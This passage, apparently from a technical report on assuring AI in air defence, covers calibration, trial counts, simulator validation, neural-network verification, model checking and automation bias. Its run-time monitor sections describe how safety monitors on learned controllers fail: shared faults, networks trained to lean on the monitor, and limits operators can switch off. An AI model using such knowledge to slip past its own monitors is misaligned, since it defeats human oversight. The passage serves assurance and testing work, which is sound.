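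VanHerck said fighters had also chased unexplained tracks in earlier years, which NORAD sometimes attributed to birds or weather and sometimes never explained. Sean Kirkpatrick, who ran the Pentagon office that investigates unidentified objects, told the Senate Armed Services Committee in *Hearing to Receive Testimony on the Mission, Activities, Oversight, and Budget* (2023) that most objects reported to his office looked like balloons, drones, clutter or other ordinary things, but many cases remained unresolved, mainly for lack of data. Testers therefore need an "unresolved" category. If 80 of 100 alarms are false, one is real and 19 are unresolved, the share of real alarms could be anywhere from 1% to 20%, and a report should give both figures.

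At the same hearing, Senator Kirsten Gillibrand warned that opening up the filters can overload the people and systems that analyse data in real time. Suppose a lower gate adds 5,000 slow tracks a day to the 10,000 in the earlier example. Birds look more like balloons than airliners do, so the false alarm rate on these tracks might be 5% instead of 1%. The sector would then get 350 false alarms a day instead of 100. But a test that starts after the filter would not count the threats missed because of the higher gate. If the filter removes half of all slow threats and the software detects 99% of the rest, such a test would give a detection rate of 99%, although the true rate for slow threats is 49.5%.

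### When 90% confidence means 90%

Threat-detection software may also attach a confidence figure to each label, which operators can use to decide what to check first. That only works if the model is calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches how often it is right (Zang, Lin and colleagues, 2026, *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments*).

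The invented figures below show how a model can be perfectly calibrated on ordinary traffic and badly wrong about a new kind of object.

| Confidence shown | Correct on ordinary traffic | Correct on a new kind of object |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 7,920 of 8,000 (99%) | 30 of 60 (50%) |
| 90% | 1,350 of 1,500 (90%) | 12 of 30 (40%) |
| 60% | 300 of 500 (60%) | 3 of 10 (30%) |
| All tracks | 9,570 of 10,000 (95.7%) | 45 of 100 (45%) |

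On the new objects, the model's average confidence is 92.4%, more than twice its accuracy. This overconfidence is barely visible in the overall figures, where average confidence across all 10,100 tracks is 95.7% and accuracy is 95.2%. Calibration therefore needs to be checked separately for unusual objects.

Many classifiers fail on unfamiliar objects because they divide 100% among the labels they know. If those labels are airliner, light aircraft, military jet and bird, the classifier has to label a balloon as one of the four. The balloon's low speed may count strongly against the first three, so the screen shows "bird, 99%". That figure reflects how much better "bird" fits than the other labels, so it can be high even when "bird" fits badly. Adding an "unknown" label helps, but developers have to train the classifier to use it with examples of unfamiliar objects, and the next new object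 may not resemble any of them.

Calibration also depends on the mix of threats and harmless tracks. Suppose developers train a model on equal numbers of each, and it is right 99% of the time when it shows "threat, 99%". In traffic where one track in 100,000 is a threat, the correct figure for the same evidence would be about 0.1%, because harmless tracks are so much more common. Engineers can correct for this if they know roughly how common threats are, but they have no comparable correction for an object the model has never seen.

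### Noticing that conditions have changed

A model can also lose accuracy in use because the clutter around its targets changes. Zang and colleagues point out that engineers seldom get the true labels in time to notice this, so they have to estimate accuracy without them. The simplest method uses the model's average confidence as the estimate, which for the new objects in the table would give 92.4% when the actual accuracy is 45%. Zang and colleagues' mathematical analysis indicates that such estimates tend to be too high when conditions shift. Another method is to train a second detector on the same data and count how often the two disagree, but this misses any errors they share.

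One method compares the probabilities that a detector assigns to each class with the share of each class in its training data. If 10% of the training echoes were targets and the detector assigns only 3% of its total probability to targets, the gap is taken as a sign of errors. In its developers' experiments on measured radar data, the method consistently gave better error estimates than other label-free methods.

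This could go wrong in air defence, because a raid or an unusually quiet night also changes the share of targets. Zang and colleagues themselves note that unlabelled data and a model's outputs generally cannot establish how accurate the model is without further assumptions about the new data. An alert from such a method is a good reason to check real cases, but it cannot replace checking them.

Some evidence of how far accuracy can fall when conditions change comes from radars that recognise what people are doing from the small frequency shifts their movements cause. *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Self-supervised Vision Backbones Survives Distribution Shift* (2026) cites a best result of 96.6% on a public benchmark from the University of Glasgow. The benchmark's creators found that classifiers trained on younger people lost roughly 10 to 20 percentage points when tested on older adults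 in care settings. The two results come from different classifiers, but a loss of that size from 96.6% would raise the error rate from 3.4% to about 13% to 23%.

The same study tested how well models adapt to changed conditions when given ten labelled examples of each activity. Retraining the whole network failed badly on a different dataset. Freezing the network and training only a small classifier on top adapted too little when people's orientation to the radar changed. Performance may drop more or less for aircraft than for people, but air defence may not even have ten examples. When Pelletier testified in mid-February 2023, NORAD had one confirmed surveillance balloon to learn from, and searchers had not recovered any of the three later objects.

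### How many trials a claim needs

Suppose a developer claims that software misses no more than 1% of threats. If the true miss rate is *p*, the software detects any one threat with probability 1 − *p*, and detects *n* in a row with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, provided the trials are independent. Testers want a failure-free run to be unlikely if the software is as bad as *p*. For a confidence level *C*, they therefore need (1 − *p*)^*n* to be no more than 1 − *C*. Taking logarithms gives the number of trials:

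*n* = ln(1 − *C*) / ln(1 − *p*)

To claim with 95% confidence that software has a miss rate below 1%, testers need 299 trials without a miss. For a miss rate below 0.1%, they need 2,995. As a rule of thumb, the number of trials needed is three divided by the claimed miss rate. The 95% confidence means that software with a true miss rate of 1% or worse would have less than a 5% chance of completing 299 trials without a miss, not that the software has a 95% chance of meeting the claim.

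Good software can also fail the test. Software with a true miss rate of 0.1%, ten times better than the claim requires, has a 26% chance of at least one miss in 299 trials. Testers can plan for this by allowing one miss in a longer test.

| Claimed maximum miss rate | Trials with no failures allowed | Trials with one failure allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

The engineers have to choose the longer test in advance. If they plan 299 trials, see one miss and stop there, the result supports only a claim that the miss rate is at most about 1.6%. If they decide to continue to 473 trials after seeing the miss, software with a true miss rate of exactly 1% would pass about 7.6% of the time instead of 5%, because it has a second chance to pass. Fixing the fault that caused the miss creates a new version, so the count restarts from zero unless the engineers can show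 that the fix affected nothing else.

Real threats are too rare to provide these numbers. At one every ten days, as in the invented example, 299 threats would take more than eight years and 2,995 would take 82. Even if each of NORAD's 16 interceptions of Russian aircraft in 2025 counted as an attack, 299 would take nearly 19 years at that rate. Harmless tracks are much more common. To support a claim that the false alarm rate is below one in 100,000, testers need about 300,000 of them, which would take a month at 10,000 tracks a day.

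A month of traffic contains many of the same airline flights every day, however, so those tracks are not independent. Test cases for threats often resemble each other too. Suppose that 299 trials consist of 13 attack scenarios, each run 23 times with small changes. If the repeats of a scenario always succeed or fail together, the testers really have 13 trials, and a perfect score supports a miss rate of only about 21%. For partial resemblance, statisticians use the approximation

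effective number of trials = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

where *m* is the number of runs per scenario and *ρ* measures how alike their results are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With *ρ* at 0.5, the 299 runs are worth about 25 independent trials and support a miss rate of about 11%. A perfect score contains no information about *ρ*, because there are no failures to show whether they cluster. Testers have to estimate it from earlier versions that did fail.

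The claim also holds only for the mix of conditions in the test. Brookings' *The testing and explainability challenge facing human-machine teaming* describes a hypothetical machine that is 90% accurate but fails every time in poor visibility. If a tenth of its tests took place in poor visibility and it passed all the others, its accuracy would fall to 50% in a place where visibility was poor half the time. If NORAD wanted to show a miss rate below 1% in each of five conditions, such as low altitude or heavy clutter, it would need 299 independent trials in each, or 1,495 in all. The result would still be an estimate from a sample, because a guarantee over all inputs requires mathematical proof.

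### Simulated attacks and the simulator's own errors

Real attacks are too rare to fill a test of this size, so most of the threats in it have to be artificial. ARLIS's *Should you Rely on That AI?*, a report on a 2021 workshop at a University of Maryland laboratory, recommends using simulation to map common and unusual cases before a system enters service, and making test conditions match the conditions of use. One way to do both is to add the echoes a cruise missile would have produced to a day of recorded radar data. The recording already contains real birds, weather and airliners, so only the missile is artificial. Engineers can repeat the attack thousands of times on an offsite copy of the system, from different directions and in different weather.

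Such a test is reliable only if the artificial echoes closely resemble real ones. To validate the simulator, engineers can fly a friendly aircraft past a radar on a known route, simulate the same flight, and compare the strength of the echoes, the gaps in the track and the errors in position. They should use flights that played no part in building the simulator, since it may reproduce the flights it was built from well and others badly.

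They should then run the threat detector on both sets of data. Suppose it detects 196 of 200 simulated flights but only 184 of 200 real ones. The gap is 6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2 to 10, so the simulated flights are probably too easy to detect.

Engineers can look for subtler differences by training a separate classifier to tell real echoes from simulated ones. If the classifier does no better than guessing, it has found no difference, though a better one might. If it is right 95% of the time, something gives the simulated echoes away, perhaps noise that is too smooth. A threat detector trained in the same simulator may have learned to recognise that giveaway instead of the missile, and could score almost perfectly in tests but miss a real attack.

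Running more simulations does not solve this problem. About 300,000 simulated attacks without a miss would support a claimed miss rate of 0.001% inside the simulator. But if the validation flights show only that simulated and real detection rates agree to within two percentage points, the real detection rate could still be as low as 98%. Real flights are expensive, so the number testers can fly, rather than computing power, will usually limit how strong a claim they can make.

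Friendly aircraft are also imperfect substitutes for enemy missiles, and testers may not know exactly the missiles' size on radar, speed and flight path. Testers can vary each of these over a plausible range and report the worst result as well as the average. A detector that finds 99% of missiles overall might find only 70% of the smallest, and an attacker who learned this would send small missiles.

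A simulator also contains only the attacks that somebody thought of. One built before 2023 around the aircraft and cruise missiles that NORAD was looking for might have contained no balloons, so a detector that ignored every balloon could have passed all its tests. People who did not design the detector should therefore write some of the scenarios, including objects that fit none of its labels and that it must report as "unknown" to pass.

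## Mathematical proof and monitoring during operation

A mathematical proof can cover attacks that nobody thought to simulate, as long as they fall within a defined range of inputs. It needs a model of the system, a precise property that the system should have, and a method that covers every permitted input. *Human-Automation Interaction Design for Adaptive Cruise Control Systems of Ground Vehicles* lists two main methods, automated theorem proving and model checking. Theorem proving derives the property from the model by logical steps, and model checking searches every state that the model can reach. If the model leaves out something important, the proof is still valid for the model but may not hold for the real system. Proof is therefore a very strong form of verification but contributes little to validation.

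### A label that small errors cannot change

Imagine software that combines two measurements of the silent aircraft to decide whether to label it "airliner". The first, *x*₁, describes how well its speed and altitude fit an airliner. The second, *x*₂, describes how far it is from the nearest filed route. Both use scales on which 0 is the average for all traffic. The score is

*s* = 0.6*x*₁ − 0.4*x*₂

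and the software displays "airliner" if *s* is above 0.2. With *x*₁ = 0.9 and *x*₂ = 0.1, the score is 0.5, which leaves a margin of 0.3.

Radar measurements contain errors. If the two errors are *δ*₁ and *δ*₂, and neither is larger than *ε* in either direction, the change in the score is

|0.6*δ*₁ − 0.4*δ*₂| ≤ 0.6|*δ*₁| + 0.4|*δ*₂| ≤ *ε*(0.6 + 0.4) = *ε*

Any linear score can change by at most *ε* times the sum of the absolute weights. The minus sign does not reduce this limit, because the two errors may go in opposite directions. At *ε* = 0.2 the score cannot fall below 0.3, so the label cannot change. At *ε* = 0.4 it can fall to 0.1, which happens when the first input reads 0.4 too low and the second 0.4 too high. That pair of errors is a counterexample, and engineers can replay it on the real software.

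Random testing could easily miss such a pair. At *ε* = 0.32 the label can still flip, but only if both errors are close to their worst values. If errors are spread evenly over the permitted range, this happens in about 0.2% of cases, so a run of 299 random trials has a 54% chance of containing no flip. An enemy who could distort the measurements would choose the worst pair.

The proof shows that the label is stable, not that it is correct. If a bomber flew at an airliner's speed along an airliner's route, the same calculation would prove that the wrong label is stable. The proof also depends on *ε*, which describes the radars and which engineers can measure but not prove. If the track jumps to a neighbouring aircraft, both inputs may change by far more than 0.2.

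### From one score to a neural network

A neural network computes weighted sums in layers. In many networks, each node then applies a rule called a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. Each ReLU has two cases, so a network with 300 of them has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, far too many to check one by one.

Network verifiers avoid most of this work by calculating limits on each node's output. In a toy network, let *x* be an aircraft's distance in kilometres to the right of its planned route, with negative numbers for the left. One node outputs *x* when it is positive and 0 otherwise, another does the same with −*x*, and the network adds the two to get the distance from the route. Engineers want to prove that the result never exceeds 15 km while *x* stays between −10 and 10. Each node outputs between 0 and 10,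 so the first estimate of the maximum is 20 km, which is too high to prove the 15 km limit.

The estimate is too high because the two nodes can never both output 10. The verifier therefore splits the problem at *x* = 0. The second node outputs 0 to the right of the route and the first outputs 0 to the left, so the result is at most 10 on either side, which completes the proof. Leading verifiers combine tighter limits with many such splits, a technique called branch and bound.

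A verifier is sound if it never reports a proof of something false, and complete if it always reaches an answer eventually. According to *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), the leading tools usually give up completeness to handle large networks. They can then fail to prove a true property, as the first estimate did in the toy network.

### What verifiers could handle in 2017 and in 2026

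The classic case is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. An early prototype used 45 small neural networks to advise the aircraft whether to turn. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved, for example, that some of these networks always report no conflict if the other aircraft is far enough away. Each network had 300 ReLU nodes, whereas earlier specialised tools could handle only networks with 10 to 20 hidden nodes. The paper also showed that verifying such properties is NP-complete in general, so no known method is fast in every case.

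Verifying these networks is now routine. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report on a contest that included 186 ACAS Xu questions, each pairing a network with a property. The original runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 questions with a limit of 116 seconds for each. They proved the property in 139 cases and found counterexamples in the other 47, so attempting a proof is also a good way to find faults.

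The table shows some results for the winning tool, α,β-CROWN. Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a network.

| Networks | Parameters | Questions settled |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| Predicting the remaining life of aircraft components | 60,000 to 262,000 | 62 of 62 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 of 200 |
| VGG-16, an image classifier | 138 million | 18 of 18 |
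| Whole main track of the contest | up to 138 million | 3,164 of 3,373 |

A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. Each VGG-16 question covered a narrow range of inputs because it concerned changes to the pixels of a particular picture. The transformers are about 2,000 times smaller but use more complicated operations than ReLUs. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer questions. That result deserves some caution, because the organisers marked 10 of ACT's answers to other questions as incorrect. The transformer questions would also seldom expose a false proof, since their designers had removed most cases with known counterexamples.

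Networks can also lose accuracy when developers train them specifically so that a verifier can prove their labels stable. In one set of image classifiers that Ladner and colleagues describe, the network that scored best on provable stability labelled 83.5% of test pictures correctly, but the verifier could prove the label both correct and stable under tiny pixel changes for only 66%.

Verifiers are software and have faults. Even α,β-CROWN gave one incorrect answer in the main track, and the tool in fourth place gave 94 that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. Many verifiers also treat the network's arithmetic as exact, while the computer that runs the network rounds its numbers. The organisers want every tool to eventually output a proof that a separate program can check. Until then, air defence testers should probably require agreement between two unrelated verifiers and a margin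 well above the rounding error. Building a second verifier now takes less work. Two researchers built Vibecheck, which came second and gave no incorrect answers in the main track, in two months with an AI coding agent.

These tools could probably prove at least simple properties of a track classifier with a few dozen inputs and several thousand parameters, but they could not do so for a language model that reads intelligence reports. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) explains that the number of possible texts grows exponentially with their length. With an assumed vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible messages of ten fragments. Proof becomes feasible only if the inputs follow a restricted form, such as a fixed template for orders. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) obtains guaranteed limits for GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million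 parameters, but only for calculations in its first two layers.

### Model checking a procedure with people in it

Model checking can cover the exchanges between operators and software. One useful property to check is that the software never sends an engagement request, which asks a unit to fire, without a recorded identification. In a hypothetical design, the software lets the commander approve a request only if an identification exists, but checks only for the approval when it sends the request. The model has four states, based on whether an identification is recorded and whether the commander has approved the request.

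| Identification recorded | Approval given | How the crew gets there | Can the software send? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Starting point | No |
| Yes | No | Operator records an identification | No |
| Yes | Yes | Commander approves | Yes |
| No | Yes | Operator withdraws the identification after the approval | Yes, which breaks the property |

The property holds as long as nobody withdraws an identification. Once the analyst adds withdrawal to the model, a model checker finds the sequence that breaks the property: record, approve, withdraw, send. The remedy is to cancel the approval whenever the identification changes, much like the approval rule for scramble orders. A model of ten tracks has about a million combinations of states, which a computer can search easily. A model of twenty has more than a trillion, so analysts have to simplify it, for example by proving that tracks do not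 affect each other and then checking only one.

Analysts represent operator error as extra steps in the model. The operator may skip an action, repeat it, or do it too early or to the wrong track, and the checker tests each error at every point. *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (2023) cites studies that start from a model of the operator's task, including one from 2014 on deviations from that task. The basic method covers only whether an error is possible, not how often it happens. This makes sense for an engagement request, where the best remedy is software that blocks the error. To estimate how often a failure would occur, analysts also need error probabilities. *How to Formally Model Human in Collaborative Robotics* (2020) cites work on human reliability analysis, which estimates them.

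A model can also include what the operator believes. Some formal studies of interfaces check for mode confusion, in which an operator thinks the automation is in one mode when it is in another. Suppose one officer switches the software from a mode that waits for approval to one that acts unless someone stops it, and a colleague does not notice. The analyst gives the model one variable for the actual mode and another for the colleague's belief, and the checker searches for ways the two can differ.

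The model must also include delays. If a withdrawal takes two seconds to travel from the operator's console to the software, the request can leave in the meantime, even with the remedy in place. A proof that left out this delay would be valid for the model but would not hold in practice. The property also requires only that an identification exist, not that it be correct. The crew of the Vincennes would have satisfied it, because they had labelled the airliner before they fired.

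### A run-time monitor with a simpler fallback

Engineers who cannot prove a property of a large network can instead check each of its outputs during operation. A run-time monitor compares the output with stated limits and, if necessary, switches control to a simpler fallback. The engineers then need to prove only that the monitor and the fallback work.

*The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2025) describes a US Air Force research programme that used this approach for autonomous satellites. The satellites had to inspect or dock with another spacecraft. With researchers at Stanford, the team proved directly that a satellite controlled by one neural network would always dock eventually, and never at a dangerous speed, from any starting point in a bounded region. But the proof covered a simplified, two-dimensional docking problem. The team considered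 it a state-of-the-art result that also showed the method's limits, and relied on monitors for harder tasks.

Each safety limit in such a monitor is a function *h*(*x*) of the satellite's state *x*, and the limit holds when *h*(*x*) is at least 0. For collisions, *h* could be the distance to the other spacecraft minus the smallest distance allowed. The network proposes a command, and the monitor checks whether it would keep every limit satisfied. One type of monitor switches to a verified backup controller if the answer is no. Another type, a filter, looks for the safe command *u* closest to the proposed command *u*_des:

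minimise ‖*u* − *u*_des‖² while keeping every limit satisfied

If the network outputs a command for 5 units of thrust and only 3 are safe, the filter sends 3, whereas a switching monitor might abandon the approach. Other limits kept sensors pointed away from the Sun and the battery charged. Most versions of the monitor took less than 2 milliseconds per command on the processors tested.

A network trained with the monitor running came to depend on it in risky situations, unless the training penalised every intervention. A safeguard meant for emergencies can become part of normal operation, so testers should count interventions even when nothing goes wrong. The prototype interface lets operators change limits or switch them off during a mission. The guarantee covers only the limits that are on, so an audit trail has to include the settings. The team left studies of how operators use the interface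 to future work.

*A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues, 2026) describes a later test in which a related neural network steered a small satellite in orbit. The network had to keep a sensor within 30 degrees of a target direction and at least 45 degrees from the Sun. At about 1,250 seconds, it correctly gave up the target to avoid the Sun. A second kind of monitor, called a watchdog, uses the network's internal activity to predict how well the network will perform. The predicted performance began to fall at about 900 seconds, nearly six minutes before the satellite lost the target. This is encouraging, but it comes from a single flight test, and the published results do not include the watchdog's false alarm rate or the performance of the monitor that enforces limits.

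An air defence monitor could check that recent radar echoes support a track, or that the recommended fighters have enough fuel. If a check failed, control might pass to the older software or to an operator with the raw radar data. The main difference from space is that a satellite can often wait in a safe orbit, but an air defence crew has no similar way to wait. A manual fallback could fit into the five minutes available for the silent aircraft, but probably not into the 45 seconds for the fast object.

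### False interventions and shared faults

A monitor that guarantees a limit has to allow for errors in its own predictions, so it will sometimes intervene needlessly. If fighters must land with at least 20 minutes of fuel, and the predicted reserve can be wrong by 5 minutes either way, the monitor has to reject every plan with a predicted reserve below 25 minutes, including some that would have left almost 30. If the prediction error shrinks to 1 minute, the monitor can accept plans with a predicted reserve of 21 minutes or more, and no rejected plan would have left more than 22.

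Hobbs and colleagues accept that some monitors intervene unnecessarily, especially those that can change only high-level commands such as waypoints. This may waste fuel or observing time on a satellite, but in air defence it could block the use of the only fighters within reach. A commander may therefore need to be able to override the monitor, although the guarantee would then not cover that decision.

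The other weakness is a fault that affects both the monitor and the main system. Suppose the main software makes a dangerous error in 1% of cases and the monitor misses 1% of those errors. If the failures are independent, a dangerous error goes undetected in 1 case in 10,000. But if a tenth of the errors come from a false track that the monitor also uses and cannot recognise as false, the rate rises to about 11 in 10,000.

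Dunlap, van Wijk and Hobbs (2023), in *Run Time Assurance for Autonomous Spacecraft Inspection*, point out that engineers can design a monitor completely independently of the main controller. This avoids shared design mistakes, but the two may still rely on the same data, so an air defence monitor also needs data from a sensor that the main software does not use. The satellite watchdog has a similar weakness, because it depends on the inner workings of the network it watches and, like the network, learned from simulations.

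Several monitors can also fail where a single one would not. In random simulations, Dunlap and colleagues found some cases in which the spacecraft were not kept safe when each had its own monitor, but none when a central monitor covered them all. In air defence, two sectors' monitors might each approve a plan that relies on the same refuelling aircraft.

### Hostile intent has no complete definition

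The main objection to formal proof in air defence is that nobody can define "hostile intent" mathematically. Even with a definition, a hijacked aircraft and one with a broken radio can produce identical sensor data, and a program that always gives the same answer to the same data will be wrong about one of them. More information, such as a fighter pilot's report, might help, but a larger network would not.

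Engineers can replace intent with a rule about what sensors can observe. For example, a track might count as threatening if it has no radio contact, matches no flight plan and approaches the coast at more than 800 km/h. Even if engineers proved that the software applies this rule perfectly, it would still classify an airliner with a dead radio and a misfiled flight plan as a threat, and miss a bomber flying at 790 km/h. Hobbs and colleagues acknowledge that engineers cannot always define every constraint mathematically, and describe monitors that project a vehicle's path forward instead. This works for collisions because everyone agrees on what a collision is, but not for intent, because a hijacked aircraft and a lost one may follow the same path.

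Engineers cannot prove that software recognises hostile aircraft, because hostile intent has no mathematical definition, but they can prove properties that do not depend on one. Image classifiers raise the same difficulty, since nobody has a mathematical definition of a dog. Verifiers avoid it by proving that the label of a given picture stays the same when the pixels change slightly. Air defence engineers can similarly prove that the software never labels an aircraft "hostile" by itself, or that an "unknown" label remains until an operator changes it. These properties limit the harm from a wrong judgement but do not prevent the software from making one.

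### Which parts of the chain engineers can prove

Official accounts of CBC2 mention neither formal proofs nor run-time monitors. The table shows what would be possible in principle for such a system.

| Part of the chain | What engineers can prove | What they must measure or judge |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated data | The software never removes the mark from a simulated message | Whether test data can enter by a route outside the model |
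| Conventional tracking software | It calculates speed and time to the coast as specified | Radar errors, and whether the track follows the right aircraft |
| Small learned classifier | Small errors do not change the label of a given track | Whether the label is right |
| Large learned model | Limits on some internal calculations | Almost everything else |
| Sending of orders | No order leaves without the required entries | Whether the entries are correct |
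| Recommended launch | The plan respects stated limits on fuel and range | Whether launching is wise |
| Operator's decision | Which actions the interface allows | Whether the operator chooses well |

Proofs about conventional software still take a lot of work, because someone has to state what each part requires and guarantees. Language models can now write some of these statements. In *ConVer* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 helped to verify 7 of 11 difficult small programs, and the other two models tested helped to verify 6 each. Claude Haiku 4.5 is a small model that newer ones have overtaken, so its result probably understates what is possible now.

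Proofs about separate parts can be combined only if each part meets the assumptions of the next part's proof. The stability proof for the silent aircraft's label assumes that no input is wrong by more than 0.2. If measurements show that radar errors stay within that limit on 99.9% of tracks, the proof does not cover the other 0.1%, which could include the tracks that an enemy is jamming.

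## Testing whether operators rely on the machine when they should

A proof can establish which actions an interface allows, but testing whether operators choose well among them requires trials with people. These trials should measure reliance, which is what operators do with the machine's advice, but many studies have measured trust instead. *IMPACTS* (Hou, Ho and Dunwoody, 2021) gives the usual definition of trust as an attitude towards another agent about the risk of depending on it to reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain.

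Whether an operator relies on software can differ from whether they trust it. A crew commander who distrusts the software may still follow it when only 45 seconds remain, because there is no time to do anything else. Another may trust it completely but still telephone air traffic control because the procedure requires a call. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments on AI advice and cites recent evidence that trust scores do not show whether people rely on AI appropriately. A high score could come from an operator who has seen the software perform well or from one who never checks it.

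### Counting two kinds of mistake

To measure calibrated reliance, testers need to count how often operators accept and reject both right and wrong advice. In a hypothetical trial, operators judge whether each of 1,000 tracks is an airliner. They give their own answer, see the software's answer, and then enter a final one. They count as accepting the advice if their final answer matches the software's.

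| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice right | 855 | 45 | 900 |
| Advice wrong | 40 | 60 | 100 |

The operators accept 40 of the 100 wrong answers, an over-reliance rate of 40%. They reject 45 of the 900 right ones, an under-reliance rate of 5%. Their final answers are right on 91.5% of tracks, compared with 90% for the software alone.

The operators over-rely on the software, but their overall acceptance rate doesn't show it. They accept 89.5% of the advice, which almost equals the software's accuracy and looks like good calibration. They also don't show two of the three possible signs of excessive reliance that *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) lists: an acceptance rate above the system's accuracy, and a higher acceptance rate for wrong advice than for right advice.

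The remaining sign depends on what people would have answered alone. Suppose that these operators are right at first on 80% of tracks, whether or not the software is right. On the 100 tracks where the software is wrong, they start with the right answer on 80 and abandon it on 20 of those, or 25%. On the 900 tracks where the software is right, they start with the wrong answer on 180 and correct it on 135 of those, or 75%. Reliance would count as excessive if operators abandoned right answers at a higher rate than they corrected wrong ones, so these operators pass again, although they fail to catch 40% of the software's errors.

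Wrong advice changed the operator's mind on only 20 of those 40 tracks. On the other 20, the operator had already made the same mistake and the software confirmed it. The aircraft gets the wrong label in both cases, but a tester who wants to improve the display needs separate figures for them. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) distinguishes such cases by recording how often people switch to correct advice and how often they keep a correct answer against wrong advice.

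Researchers can only get such figures if people answer before they see the advice. Raees and Papangelis found this order in 20 of their 22 studies, while 4 showed the advice together with the case (some used both). An air defence display may show the software's label as soon as the track appears, so the operator never forms a separate opinion. Operators may therefore look more independent in the usual experiment than they would be on shift.

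### Why a human check is not automatically independent

Suppose that software mislabels 1% of tracks and operators miss 10% of those errors. The wrong label then survives on 0.1% of tracks, or 10 of the 10,000 tracks a day in the earlier example. But if testers measured the 10% when operators were working without the software, the figure may not hold once a label is on the screen. The operators may look for evidence that fits the label, or stop looking sooner. If they now miss 60% of the errors, 0.6% of tracks keep a wrong label, or 60 a day. In general,

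share of tracks with a surviving machine error = *e* × *m*

where *e* is the machine's error rate and *m* is the share of its errors that operators miss while using it. Operators can also introduce errors of their own by rejecting good advice, which this formula leaves out.

The miss rate can be high even if nobody defers to the software. Both the software and the operator may misidentify an aircraft at the edge of radar coverage because they have the same poor data. Testers can separate the effect of deference from that of poor data by having some operators identify the same difficult tracks without the software's advice. If the unaided operators miss 30% of the cases that the software got wrong, and operators with the software miss 60%, the advice accounts for the extra 30 percentage points.

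Researchers call this effect automation bias, which means relying on automation more than its accuracy justifies. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which people act on wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they fail to act because the automation raised no alert. Accepting a wrong "scheduled airliner" label for the silent aircraft would be an error of commission, while overlooking the aircraft because the software did not flag it would be an error of omission. A table of accepted and rejected advice cannot include omissions, so testers also have to plant threats that the software ignores and count how many the operators find.

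Measuring *m* takes a lot of ordinary traffic. Testers need about 92 machine errors to estimate a miss rate of about 60% to within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence. At an error rate of 1%, they would need about 9,200 tracks to see that many errors. If every track took the full check of 3 minutes 20 seconds, the trial would need more than 500 hours of operators' time.

Testers can shorten the trial by planting errors in 10% of tracks, but this may change the behaviour they want to measure. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation of varying accuracy. Operators who see a wrong label every few minutes will probably be more alert than those who see one a week. Testers could run the trial with errors in 10%, 5% and 2% of tracks. If the miss rate rises as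 errors become rarer, testers should expect an even higher rate in service.

### The Canadian combat-identification experiments

Experiments with an identification aid for soldiers offer a way to decide how much operators should rely on a machine. Wang, Jamieson and Hollands, and later Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson, studied the aid for Canada's defence research agency. Bryant (2009), of the same agency, summarises the work in *Combat Identification (15au)*. A device on the soldier's rifle sends a laser signal to a target, and a working transponder on a friendly soldier's helmet replies. If there is no reply, the target may be an enemy, a civilian or a friend with a faulty transponder. Air defence operators face much the same problem when an aircraft does not reply to an identification signal.

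The researchers measured reliance with signal detection theory, which separates how well people can tell enemies from friends (sensitivity) from how readily they shoot (response bias). One measure of bias is a threshold, *β*. A soldier with a threshold of 2 shoots only if what they see is at least twice as likely to come from an enemy as from a friend. If correct decisions cost nothing, the best threshold is

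*β* = (share of friends / share of enemies) × (cost of shooting a friend / cost of sparing an enemy)

In an invented example, 80% of targets that do not reply are enemies and the rest are friends. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the best threshold is 0.25. A soldier who shoots 84% of the silent enemies and 16% of the silent friends has a threshold of about 1, under the theory's standard assumptions. That threshold would be best if enemies and friends were equally common, so the soldier is underusing the aid. With the best threshold, the soldier would shoot 95% of the enemies and 38% of the friends, and would be wrong about 11% of targets instead of 16%.

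But if shooting a friend is four times as bad as sparing an enemy, the best threshold becomes 1 and the soldier is already using the aid perfectly. So testers cannot judge whether reliance is appropriate until someone decides how bad each mistake is. That decision, like the choice between approval and veto, will differ between sending fighters to investigate and opening fire.

In the first experiment, participants had difficulty estimating how reliable the aid was. Those who believed it was more reliable tended to trust it more, and those who trusted it more tended to rely on it more, but belief and reliance were not highly correlated. Bryant concludes that trust links the two. This is plausible. If belief affected reliance only through trust, and each step had a correlation of 0.6, the correlation between belief and reliance would be only 0.36. Participants' trust and reliance became appropriate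 when the researchers told them the aid's true reliability.

The second experiment varied how participants activated the aid and how it displayed its answer. These changes affected trust but generally did not affect reliance. A designer who used only a trust questionnaire could have wrongly concluded that the changes affected how much participants relied on the aid.

The third experiment compared ways of showing reliability. Participants distinguished enemies from friends better when a graphic faded as the aid became less reliable. They also relied on the aid more appropriately when its answer and its reliability appeared together rather than separately. For an air defence display, this suggests fading the "scheduled airliner" label when the flight-plan match is poor, instead of putting a percentage in a corner.

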